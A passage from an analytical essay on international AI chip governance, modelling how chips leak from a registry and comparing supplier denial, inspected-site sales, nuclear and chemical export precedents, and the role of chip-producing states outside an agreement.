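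MIRI worries about a simpler version, in which a member moves the forbidden research to a non-member. If the member brings the chips home instead, it has to smuggle them, but its government keeps control of the power supply, the staff and the secret.

The scheme's weakness is that the exports are on record. A careful technical body would ask why thousands of used chips were going to a country with few data centres. A patient government might instead sell small lots through several firms over some years.

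If it succeeds, inspectors have to find the building by other means, which work poorly on small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, the draw of roughly 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and an installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, whose software spotted every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But newer chips draw less power for the same work, which makes a cluster of a given capacity easier to hide.

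### Why traffic moves to the weakest point

Smugglers choose between routes largely on cost. Smuggled servers can fetch roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and that margin has to cover freight, false papers, bribes and the occasional seizure. When one country starts opening boxes, smugglers do not have to bear the full cost of its vigilance. They pay only the difference between that route and the next cheapest. With a margin of 50 per cent or more, a route that adds 10 per cent to the price is still good business. Closing nineteen routes out of twenty may therefore stop rather little, provided the twentieth can carry the traffic. (A country that normally buys 500 chips a year could not suddenly take 50,000 without attracting attention.)

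The evidence that chips actually move this way is weaker than the argument that they would. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent from a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware notes that the surge followed tighter enforcement against smuggling. But Malaysia may simply have been entering the cloud business, and buyers were rushing to buy before a new American export rule took effect.

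If chip traffic does move to non-members, the number of members is a poor measure of how much a registry covers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so a registry with only those two members would cover around four-fifths of it. Scher and Thiergart similarly favour concentrating chips in few countries, because fewer governments would then have to cooperate.

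Even a registry that covered 99.9 per cent of the world's 20.2 million chips would leave about 20,000 outside. A registry with 190 members would leak 10,000 chips a year if its one outside customer bought 50,000 a year and diverted a fifth of them. If a registry had only 30 members but they sold nothing to outsiders, it would leak only the chips that smugglers could take from those members.

### A simple model of the leak

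The yearly leak, L, can be written as a sum over the non-members:

L = (R<sub>1</sub> × d<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> × d<sub>2</sub> + …) + U + P

R is the number of chips a non-member receives in a year, including chips passing through its ports, and d is the share diverted. U is undetected diversion from members, and P is untracked production, mainly in chip-making states outside the agreement. R, U and P are in H100-equivalents. The figures in the table are invented to show how the sum works.

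| Source | Chips received | Share diverted | Yearly leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large buyer | 20,000 | 3% | 600 |
| Small trading hub | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Careful buyer | 10,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Undetected diversion from members | | | 200 |
| Untracked production | | | 0 |
| Total | | | 1,200 |

The careful buyer takes ten times as many chips as the trading hub but adds nothing to the leak. Persuading the hub to join looks like the best option because it would remove 400 chips a year, but the leak would return to 1,200 if the hub's customers turned to the large buyer and pushed its diverted share from 3 to 5 per cent. This dependence between the shares is the main reason to distrust any forecast that adds up non-members one at a time.

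Diverted chips accumulate. If S is the stock outside the record and f is the share of it that drops out each year through failure or age, then

S at the end of the year = S at the start × (1 − f) + L

With a leak of 1,200 chips a year and f at 20 per cent, a stock that starts at zero reaches 1,200 after one year, 2,160 after two and about 4,000 after five. It levels off at L ÷ f, or 6,000, when losses match the leak. Even if every leak stopped once the stock had levelled off, about 1,000 chips would remain eight years later.

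The value of f deserves some scepticism. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years, and MIRI expects the stock in non-members to dwindle as chips break down and become obsolete. Breakdowns remove chips, but obsolescence mostly makes them uncompetitive. That matters much less to a covert programme trying to reach a fixed number of operations than to a cloud company, because an old H100 performs as many operations a second as a new one. If only 10 per cent of chips drop out each year, the same leak builds towards a stock of 12,000 chips.

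The model also leaves out the chips that non-members keep. In the example, most of the 31,000 chips that non-members receive each year stay where the sellers sent them, so their location is roughly known, but nobody inspects how they are used. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. On that view all 31,000 count, and the leak includes only those that members would also have trouble finding.

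### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Whether 1,200 chips a year is a large leak depends on what the chips can do. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the limit in MIRI's draft, which is 32 chip-years of work (a chip-year is one H100 running for a year). The same work would take 240 H100s about 49 days.

A 240-chip cluster is realistic, since the 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 would have held that many at eight chips each. At roughly $400,000 a server, they probably contained chips faster than the H100, so 49 days may be an overestimate for that shipment.

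The calculation assumes half of peak speed and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues call these settings "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit numbers and a quarter of peak speed, the run takes 128 chip-years, or about 195 days on 240 chips. Smuggled chips of mixed types, bought from several dealers, might well run nearer the slower speed. The calculation also excludes the computing power a secret developer would spend on experiments and failed runs.

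A run at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit is now small. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as many operations, or about 35 days on 1,000 chips. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. But a run need not be that large to produce a leading model. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and many far less.

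The table applies the same assumptions to each size of run.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-years | On 240 chips | On 1,000 chips | On 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit in MIRI's draft | 10<sup>24</sup> | 32 | 49 days | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| Ten times that limit | 10<sup>25</sup> | 320 | 1.3 years | 117 days | 12 days |
| Upper bound for most 2026 Claude models | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3,200 | 13 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |
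| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 16,000 | 67 years | 16 years | 1.6 years |

A shipment of 240 chips is useless for anything like a present-day frontier run, but a few years of steady leakage could add up to 5,000 chips. That many could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under eight months, at a site too small for satellites to detect reliably.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the Anthropic disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that the disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more. Both points seem right. The disclosure lowers the number of hidden chips that should worry inspectors, but it does not show that the very best models take little computing power to train.

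### When a leak is too small to matter

One could object that a registry doesn't need to be perfect. The chips that escape it are a tiny share of the world's total and end up scattered among many buyers, while training a dangerous model would require gathering thousands of them in one place. This argument is reasonable, and its strength depends mostly on the limit the agreement sets.

MIRI's draft allows unregistered clusters that would need two years for a forbidden run, which gives a standard for "too small". By the same standard, a leak is tolerable if all the escaped chips together would need at least two years for such a run. With a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a fifth of the chips dropping out each year, the tolerable leak is about three chips a year, or less than half a server, and no customs service could guarantee a leak that small.

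Koopmanschap and Barten have compared other proposals, which set looser limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which raises the tolerable leak to about 32 chips a year. Two others would ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup>, which allows about 3,200 a year. The hypothetical leak of 1,200 would be tolerable under the 10<sup>27</sup> limit but not under the others. Even 3,200 is less than 1 per cent of the number of chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2025, though a registry should cut that smuggling a good deal.

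The tolerable leak also shrinks over time. Better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, according to the research Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, an agreement would have to lower its limit at the same rate to keep out the same abilities, and a tolerance of 3,200 chips a year would fall below 1,200 after one year and to about 120 after three. Their draft bans research into such improvements, but the ban does not bind researchers in non-member states. MIRI thinks a state short of chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage through this research. That seems plausible for a poor and isolated country, but less so for a wealthy one that can hire experienced researchers.

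The objection is strongest for small jobs. MIRI's draft also forbids using more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to further train an existing model. That much training takes only 3.2 chip-years, so the 16 chips that anyone may keep unregistered could do it in about 73 days. A small leak therefore adds little to a risk that the draft already allows within member states.

The argument that a small leak matters little is weaker when it assumes that scattered chips stay scattered. A government with money and a few years can buy them up, and chips that nobody can locate today may later be in one building. The damage to evidence also doesn't shrink in proportion to the leak. Even a non-member that diverts nothing gives every cheat elsewhere an excuse for missing or unregistered chips, unless the chips have fingerprints good enough to disprove it.

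MIRI nonetheless maintains that partial adoption can work. Its argument depends on members denying chips to non-members, which in the model sets every R close to zero and leaves only U and P. If members still could not prevent smuggling, Scher and colleagues suggest banning the production of new AI chips altogether. That would leave no new chips to smuggle, but members would also lose the ones they wanted for permitted uses.

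## Whether suppliers must go on refusing non-members

MIRI's case for partial adoption depends on supplier denial, in which producing or exporting states refuse to sell chips, or the means of making them, to certain buyers. Denial is hard to keep up because producers lose sales, the governments they refuse resent it, and most of the countries affected have no plan to build anything dangerous. A registry could reduce the need for denial by letting governments see where chips are, but they can see very little in a state that has not joined. Whether suppliers must go on refusing non-members therefore depends on what else they require of buyers there.

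### Five possible rules

Members could adopt any of five rules for sales to non-members, which the table lists from loosest to strictest.

| Rule | What enters the registry | What can leak | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open sale | The export and the arrival, after which the entry closes | Any chip sold | Members, who have to search for resold chips |
| Declared quantity cap | The same, plus a running total for each country | Any chip under the cap | Producers, and honest buyers who want more than the cap |
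| Sale to inspected sites only | Location and owner, for as long as the buyer admits inspectors | Chips moved between checks, or all of them if the checks end | Buyers, and whoever pays the inspectors |
| Presumption of denial | A few approved exports | Chips smuggled out of member states | Producers, and every buyer in the non-member |
| Full embargo, including chip-making equipment | Nothing, since no sale is lawful | Smuggled chips, and any the non-member makes itself | The same groups, plus the equipment makers |

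A quantity cap reduces leakage but does not stop it. In the invented example used earlier, three non-members receive 31,000 chips a year, and 1,200 leak, including 200 diverted from members. A cap of 5,000 chips per country would cut the leak to 750. It would also cut sales by 20,000 chips, a quarter of which would have gone to a careful buyer that diverts nothing. The cap would not affect the small trading hub, which diverts 40 per cent of the chips it receives but buys only 1,000. A uniform cap low enough to affect the hub would come close to refusing the other two non-members altogether.

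The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained caps of this kind. Most countries, including NATO members such as Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, were in a middle tier, where each could receive chips totalling 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* reports that critics, including the American semiconductor industry's trade association, thought the system unenforceable and too restrictive in key markets. The Trump administration never enforced the caps, so there is no evidence on whether they would have worked.

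### What the proposals choose

None of the main proposals would leave sales to non-members open, but they differ a good deal in how much they would refuse.

The strictest proposal is Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members and a presumption of denial for sales to non-members. It sets no minimum quantity, so the presumption of denial covers even a single server. Members could trade advanced non-AI chips freely among themselves, but could sell them to non-members only with the technical body's authorisation and tracking. This restriction might cover the processors in phones and laptops, depending on how negotiators define an advanced chip.

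Article VI is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Even a member could buy the equipment only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, after assessing the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip lasts a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. They worry most that a state will join, build a chip industry with other members' help, and then withdraw. Non-members would face the same presumption of denial for equipment as for chips. The council could also limit total annual production of AI chips, so that no member could stockpile enough for a quick start after leaving.

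The Secure Chips Agreement proposed by Belfield is narrower, covering only the best data-centre chips, which are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, and the very advanced equipment needed to make them. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check that each state applied them to its developers. Participating states would then export large quantities of these chips only to states the agency had found compliant. A state that fell short could come into compliance and ask the others to reassess. Refusal comes only in the last of Belfield's four phases, so suppliers would have a working record before relying on it.

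The two schemes also differ on China. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, which would make the largest non-member a country with its own chip industry. Scher and colleagues make the United States and China the founding members and expect most other states to follow. Refusing a few small holdouts is much easier than refusing China, and much of the disagreement over denial arises because people have different non-members in mind.

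*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify states, as international bodies already assess countries' aviation safety and money-laundering controls. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips to those states. The import rule seems firmer, since a summary of the report, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), says that the import ban "would" be one of the standards and the ban on chip exports "could" be another. The full report also recommends exploring an ownership registry for AI hardware with a unique ID for each device.

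Trager and colleagues' most useful idea for enforcement is to require a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government hopes that another will make it. Under their proposal, refusal to supply would be the default, and governments would have to make an effort to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that one key market's departure could lead others to leave in turn. They would also borrow the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control regimes, which keeps a buyer refused by one member from turning to another. Even a state that did everything the organisation asked could be unable to buy chips, because exporting governments would keep their other reasons for refusing.

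*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* leaves more to national governments. A multilateral body would set the thresholds and classify buyers, and each country's export-control agency would grant or refuse licences according to the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the number requested. The paper's model is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of sensitive goods but make their own licensing decisions. A lenient agency could approve sales that stricter ones had refused, so the scheme would badly need a no-undercut rule.

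*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from undermining either effort. Members could also control the model weights of high-risk systems. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the hardware. Non-members could still have access on conditions that the members set together, so the proposal does not require total refusal.

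### Whether registration and denial need each other

The argument for combining a registry with denial is that neither works alone. There is strong evidence that denial alone fails. The United States has refused to sell China its most advanced chips since 2022 without any registry. As Ansari explains, such controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. In the big diversion cases, the chips went first to firms in countries where the sale was allowed, such as Singapore and Malaysia. A stricter refusal to sell to China would not have stopped those sales, but a record of what happened to the chips afterwards might have exposed the diversion.

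Refusing to sell chips has some effect even without a registry. Smugglers charge a large markup, so Chinese developers have presumably had fewer chips than they would have bought freely. But governments cannot measure how well the refusal is working, because estimates of smuggling vary widely.

Suppliers need some way to keep a chip's record going, because under open sale the record ends when the chip reaches a non-member. Refusing to sell to non-members does this by keeping chips where the registry already works. An inspected site in a non-member state could do it too, if the inspections were good enough, so the argument that registration fails without refusal is only partly right.

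The invented example shows how much denial depends on the registry. Refusing all three non-members would remove the 1,000 chips they divert and cut the leak from 1,200 to 200. But if the refused buyers turned to smugglers, who took another 1,000 chips a year out of member states, the leak would be back at 1,200. That is just over 3 per cent of the 31,000 chips that the three countries used to buy. A registry with good inspections makes such smuggling difficult, since the chips would have to go missing from declared sites. Without one, it looks easy for smugglers to take more than 3 per cent.

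Denial does far better than open sale by Scher and colleagues' measure, the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Even with that much smuggling, it would add 1,200 such chips a year, compared with 31,200 under open sale. The gap is so large because most of the chips that honest buyers keep also go uninspected. Denial would therefore be less valuable to a government that worries mainly about hidden clusters than to one that worries about any uninspected computing power.

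Refusing to supply non-members also helps inspectors by keeping chips in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart recommend. Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing about American policy without a registry, warned that largely removing controls on countries other than China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. It preferred to sort countries into tiers and treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably.

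### The case against refusing

Denying a country chips gives it a reason to make its own and to get more out of the ones it has. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives this as one reason chips will not be a permanent chokepoint. Export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model, relying on better memory management and synthetic data. Huawei had already surprised American officials in 2023 with a phone that export controls on 5G technology should have prevented.

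Belfield replied in 2024 that existing export controls already create these incentives, that diversion was relatively small, and that an independent chip industry was years if not decades away. The point about diversion is weaker now, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled in 2025. The point about industry is sound for most possible holdouts, such as trading hubs and oil exporters, which could not build an advanced chip industry in response to a refusal, especially if members also withheld chipmaking equipment. China could, and to some degree already has, so this objection is strongest against a scheme that leaves China out.

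The effect of Chatham House's point about efficiency depends on why governments refuse to sell chips. Better algorithms make refusal less effective at keeping a rival behind, because the rival gets more from each chip. But if governments want to prevent training runs above some level of ability, better algorithms are a reason to sell fewer chips, because each leaked chip becomes more dangerous. At some point those runs could become so small that neither refusal nor a registry would help.

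Belfield expects the Secure Chips Agreement to face the same complaint as the NPT, that it divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. The reply is that states can join the agreement, whereas the 2024 export controls on China cut off its access to advanced chips. Scher and colleagues have a stronger reply, because their limit on training runs would also bind the United States and China, while the NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. But their equipment rule would restore some of the hierarchy, because either founding power could block any other member from buying the machines to make its own chips. A state could therefore join, obey every rule and still depend on those two powers.

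The cost in lost sales depends on which countries stay out. Judging by shares of the world's AI computing power, producers would lose at most about 18 per cent of sales if the United States and China both joined, and that much only if no other country did. If only China stayed out, they would lose about 10 per cent. These figures are a rough guide, since export controls have already held down China's share and demand elsewhere may grow. Belfield noted in 2024 that the best chips were in short supply, and while that remains true, a producer that refuses an order can sell the chips to somebody else. The Carnegie Endowment warns more broadly that too much control would cut American companies off from major markets and probably slow AI development, though supporters of MIRI's draft would regard slower development as the purpose.

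The hardest objection to answer seems to be that denial punishes harmless states. A country might be outside only because its parliament has not yet voted on joining, and suppliers would refuse chips to its hospitals and universities along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues' proposal softens this effect. Its presumption of denial allows exceptions, and people in non-member states could still use monitored chips in member states over a network, unless the members restricted that too.

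Members could also exempt small orders, though whether this is safe depends on the training limit. If each of 50 non-members could buy 16 H100-equivalents a year, the total would be 800. Under an agreement that banned only runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, that would be well within the tolerable leak of about 3,200 chips a year. Under MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the tolerable leak is only about three chips a year, so the exemption would be far too large if anyone gathered the chips in one place.

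A government's good intentions offer little protection against chip diversion. The people prosecutors have accused of it are mostly company executives, brokers and traders, not officials. A well-meaning state with a busy port and weak customs could leak more chips than a suspicious one that guards its data centres closely.

### Selling only to inspected sites

Under an inspected-site rule, a supplier sells chips to a named data centre in a non-member on condition that inspectors may check the chips for as long as they work. The chips' registry entry stays open during that time. Versions of this rule already exist. Under the US Data Center Validated End User programme, operators of approved foreign data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing American data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi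 Arabia, with security safeguards.

How much such a rule can achieve depends on the checks. Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that the US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. The table combines methods that work in similar ways. The effectiveness ratings are based on Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, not on field tests.

| Check | What a good result shows | How a cheat could defeat it | Rating |
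| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export documents | The paperwork agrees from seller to site | Forged documents | Low |
| On-site inspection | The sampled chips were there that day | Dummy servers with real labels | High |
| Live video | Equipment that looks right is in the room | Synthetic video or a staged room | Medium |
| Random return requests | The requested chip was probably nearby | Replicas or swapped serial numbers | High |
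| Response-time checks | A working chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Stolen keys or a compromised server | High |
| Customer checks, and audits of them | The buyer has no visible link to a banned organisation | Concealed ownership | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | The declared use is plausible | A front company in the right industry | Low |
| Audits of cloud providers | How much computing each customer received | Work split among several providers | Medium |

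Random return requests are the simplest of the methods that Avellar and Grunewald rate highly. An official picks a serial number from a registry, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The official compares it with the records and sends it back. In the earlier example of the cloud company that bought 1,000 chips and quietly sold 100 of them, ten random requests would include at least one missing chip about 65 per cent of the time, and thirty would do so about 96 per cent of the time.

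The company could claim that the missing chips had failed and been scrapped. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 would lose four or five chips a year, so a claim of a hundred failures would be implausible. Other sites may do worse than this one well-run centre. The low rate also suggests that diverted chips will last longer than the earlier model assumed, since it had 10 to 20 per cent dropping out each year.

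Response-time checks, which Avellar and Grunewald call delay-based location verification, do not require shipping the chip. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. It is usually closer, because signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a congested network or a deliberate detour can add delay.

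This is good enough to show that a chip in Singapore has not gone to China, but it could not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait. It also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

The checks also work only once a chip is installed and online, so they would miss a server diverted from a warehouse. Suppliers could reduce this problem by treating as missing any chip that had not responded to a check within a few weeks of delivery. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is little compared with chip makers' profits. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell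 chips.

On-site inspections provide the strongest evidence about a particular building, but they are also the most expensive and intrusive method. In light of the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that machines run, examine labels for tampering and verify the identity of the staff who meet them. One defendant in that case allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Inspectors are also scarce. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the Commerce Department's export bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think the bureau would still lack the resources it needs, so they would rely heavily on private auditors.

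The location checks do not show what a chip is doing. To find out, an auditor could calculate how much computing a cloud provider supplied to each customer by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use. But the auditor would rely on the provider's own logs, and a customer could stay under any limit by using several providers. To rule out forbidden training, the members would need monitors inside the data centre, as they would have in a member state.

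In the invented example, an inspected-site rule compares well with a quantity cap. The trading hub has no data centres to inspect, so it would receive nothing. The other two buyers could keep all 30,000 of their chips. Even if inspections at the large buyer caught nobody, the leak would fall from 1,200 to 800, provided the hub's customers did not move to the large buyer. The cap of 5,000 per country reduced the leak to 750, but it prevented 20,000 sales, compared with 1,000 under the inspected-site rule.

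The main weakness of inspected-site sales is that the checks need the consent of a government that has not joined the registry. Avellar and Grunewald themselves think that tracking chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. A supplier can write a right of inspection into the contract, but the host state can still refuse the inspectors visas or stop a chip at customs on its way to the embassy. The host state would therefore have to accept something like the terms of membership for that one site.

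Suppliers could limit their losses by shipping in instalments. A buyer of 20,000 chips might receive 2,000 at a time, with each batch depending on checks of the one before. This would work against a company that secretly resold its chips, but would do little about a government that waited until the last batch had arrived and then expelled the inspectors. Chips that stopped working without a regularly renewed permit, an option Belfield describes, would work in both cases. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a capable state, even one that feared being caught.

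### What nuclear and chemical suppliers did

Nuclear suppliers began with a rule much like selling chips only to inspected sites. Belfield cites Article III of the NPT as the model for withholding chips from states outside the safeguards, but the article requires international inspection only of the nuclear material that a supplier exports or that the buyer produces with exported equipment. A state outside the treaty could therefore run an inspected imported reactor next to an uninspected weapons plant.

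India showed the danger of weak supply conditions in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. In 1992, soon after inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the group adopted a condition known as full-scope safeguards, under which members would supply a state without recognised nuclear weapons only if it accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. In effect, suppliers went from selling to inspected sites in the NPT's holdouts, India, Pakistan and Israel, to refusing those states by default.

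In September 2008, under American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to make an exception and let its members supply India, although India had not accepted full-scope safeguards and kept its nuclear weapons. In return, India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, including 14 of its 22 power reactors, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters could point to more inspected reactors and a closer relationship with a large democracy. Critics replied that India was short of uranium, and that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free its own uranium for weapons.

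The critics' argument applies directly to chips. Suppose a non-member already has 3,000 old chips that no registry covers, and a supplier sells it 10,000 new ones for an inspected data centre. Its companies could move their ordinary work to the new chips and free the old ones for a forbidden training run, while every inspection of the new data centre found what the contract promised. Before selling, a supplier would need to know how many other chips the country had, and the only reliable way to find out would be through the nationwide declarations and inspections that come with membership.

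The exception also made it harder to refuse others. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, but China kept supplying it with reactors, arguing that it had agreed to do so before joining the group in 2004. A chip agreement with a no-undercut rule would face the same pressure as soon as one major supplier wanted an exception for a friendly state.

Scher and colleagues also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for their embargo. Its rules for trade with non-members are more graduated than their Article VI, because they depend on the chemical. The most dangerous group includes nerve agents and has hardly any civilian use, and members may not transfer these chemicals to non-members at all. The next group includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks. Members could sell these chemicals to non-members until 2000, three years after the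 convention took effect, if the buyer's government certified their use.

The third group consists of chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Members may still sell these to non-members if the receiving government certifies that the use is peaceful, names the end users and promises not to pass the chemicals on. These certificates can be false, as end-user statements were in the chip cases, and the convention gives inspectors no right to check them inside a non-member. Unlike a private company's statement, though, they make a government answerable for the promise.

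Negotiators could grade chips in a similar way, banning sales of chip-making equipment to non-members, allowing data-centre chips only at inspected sites, and requiring government certificates for weaker processors. The main disagreement is whether data-centre chips should be treated so leniently. Like phosgene, they have many ordinary uses, and O'Keefe points out that AI chips have far more benign applications than highly enriched uranium. People who think a few hundred hidden chips could contribute to a catastrophe will want to treat data-centre chips more like nerve agents.

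The chemical ban blocks few sales today because almost every country has joined. The convention had 87 members when it took effect and now has 193, leaving out only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. A chip agreement would probably also start with many states outside. Copying the convention's three-year delay would then be a serious drawback, because at the rate in the invented example, non-members would receive 93,000 chips before the refusals began.

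## Chip-producing states outside the agreement

Refusing to sell chips works on states that have to buy them, but a state with its own chip factories can manage without the sellers. Its absence also damages a registry differently. When members export a chip to an outside buyer, the registry tracks it until it arrives, so members know roughly how many chips the country has and of what kind. Chips made in an outside factory are never registered, so members can only estimate how many there are. These chips are P in the leak model, the untracked production that the invented example set at zero.

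An outside producer can also sell to anyone, including states that members refuse to supply, and it gains more customers as members' restrictions get stricter.

Outside producers mostly make their own chip models, which inspectors can tell apart from Nvidia's. If member states registered the chips of this kind they already owned and banned further imports, any unregistered one found in a member state would be proof of a breach, even if its owner claimed to have bought it from a second-hand dealer.

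### The Khan network

The best-known case of an outsider becoming a supplier is Pakistan, which developed nuclear weapons outside the NPT. In the 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. He went home with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan had him build an enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

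From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold the technology abroad, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Some of the early goods were centrifuges of a model Pakistan was replacing. Libya later ordered 10,000 of a better model and received drawings of a weapon. Much of the business ran outside Pakistan. A trading company in Dubai handled orders, and a factory in Malaysia machined components. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying Malaysian-made parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him a day later. How much the government had known is still disputed, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

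Iran and Libya were NPT members, and inspectors visited their declared sites. But the inspectors tracked nuclear material, so equipment bought from an outsider did not appear in their accounts. About sixteen years passed between the first sale and the confession. A chip registry would have the same blind spot, since a member could run a covert programme entirely on chips from an outside factory, using none from its declared data centres.

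Unlike Khan's customers, the customers of an outside chip producer would have to keep buying from it. Khan could sell his customers the means to enrich uranium for themselves, because an ordinary machine shop can make centrifuge parts. Nobody can sell a chip factory that way, so an outside producer would sell finished chips, which are ready to use on arrival but wear out.

### Who supplies which step

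A designer draws an AI chip's circuits, and a foundry prints them on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. Another firm stacks memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging firm then joins the logic dies and the memory on one base. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more. The table shows what each main state contributes.

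| State | What its firms supply | What its absence would open up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Most AI chip designs, some HBM, many of the machines that etch, coat and inspect wafers | Unregistered sales of most of the world's AI chips |
| Taiwan | About 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and advanced packaging | Unrecorded output from the main factories |
| South Korea | Most HBM | Memory for any outside producer that has logic dies |
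| Netherlands | All extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and machines for bonding dies together | New advanced factories, some years later |
| Japan | Etching, coating, grinding and cutting machines | Substitutes for American machines |
| China | Every step, mostly at a lower standard | Finished chips now, and perhaps machines later |

China is the only one of the six that could make AI chips in large numbers even if the other five opposed it. If any of the others stayed out, the harm would depend on whom it traded with.

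An agreement without the United States is hard to imagine. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship chips with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s in 2026. The governments of the countries where those chips are made could try to make registration mandatory, but they would be regulating an American company's products against the wishes of the US government.

South Korea's absence would have the quickest effect, because China's chip industry is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI modelled a case in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories. Huawei's output that year would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because it would cost over $40 billion, but Korean firms could supply that much if they were free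 to sell openly.

If the Netherlands stayed out, ASML could sell its best lithography machines to China, but a factory would need years to install and learn to use them. If Japan stayed out, the main effect would be that buyers could replace restricted American equipment with Japanese equipment. American export controls already cover one US company's machines for etching the vertical connections through stacked chips, but not the equivalent machines from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese rival.

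More than six states matter to an agreement. The bonding machines that Huawei's long-term plans depend on most come from EV Group in Austria, and Germany makes related equipment. Negotiators who invited only the famous chip countries would leave out Austria and Germany.

### Taiwan

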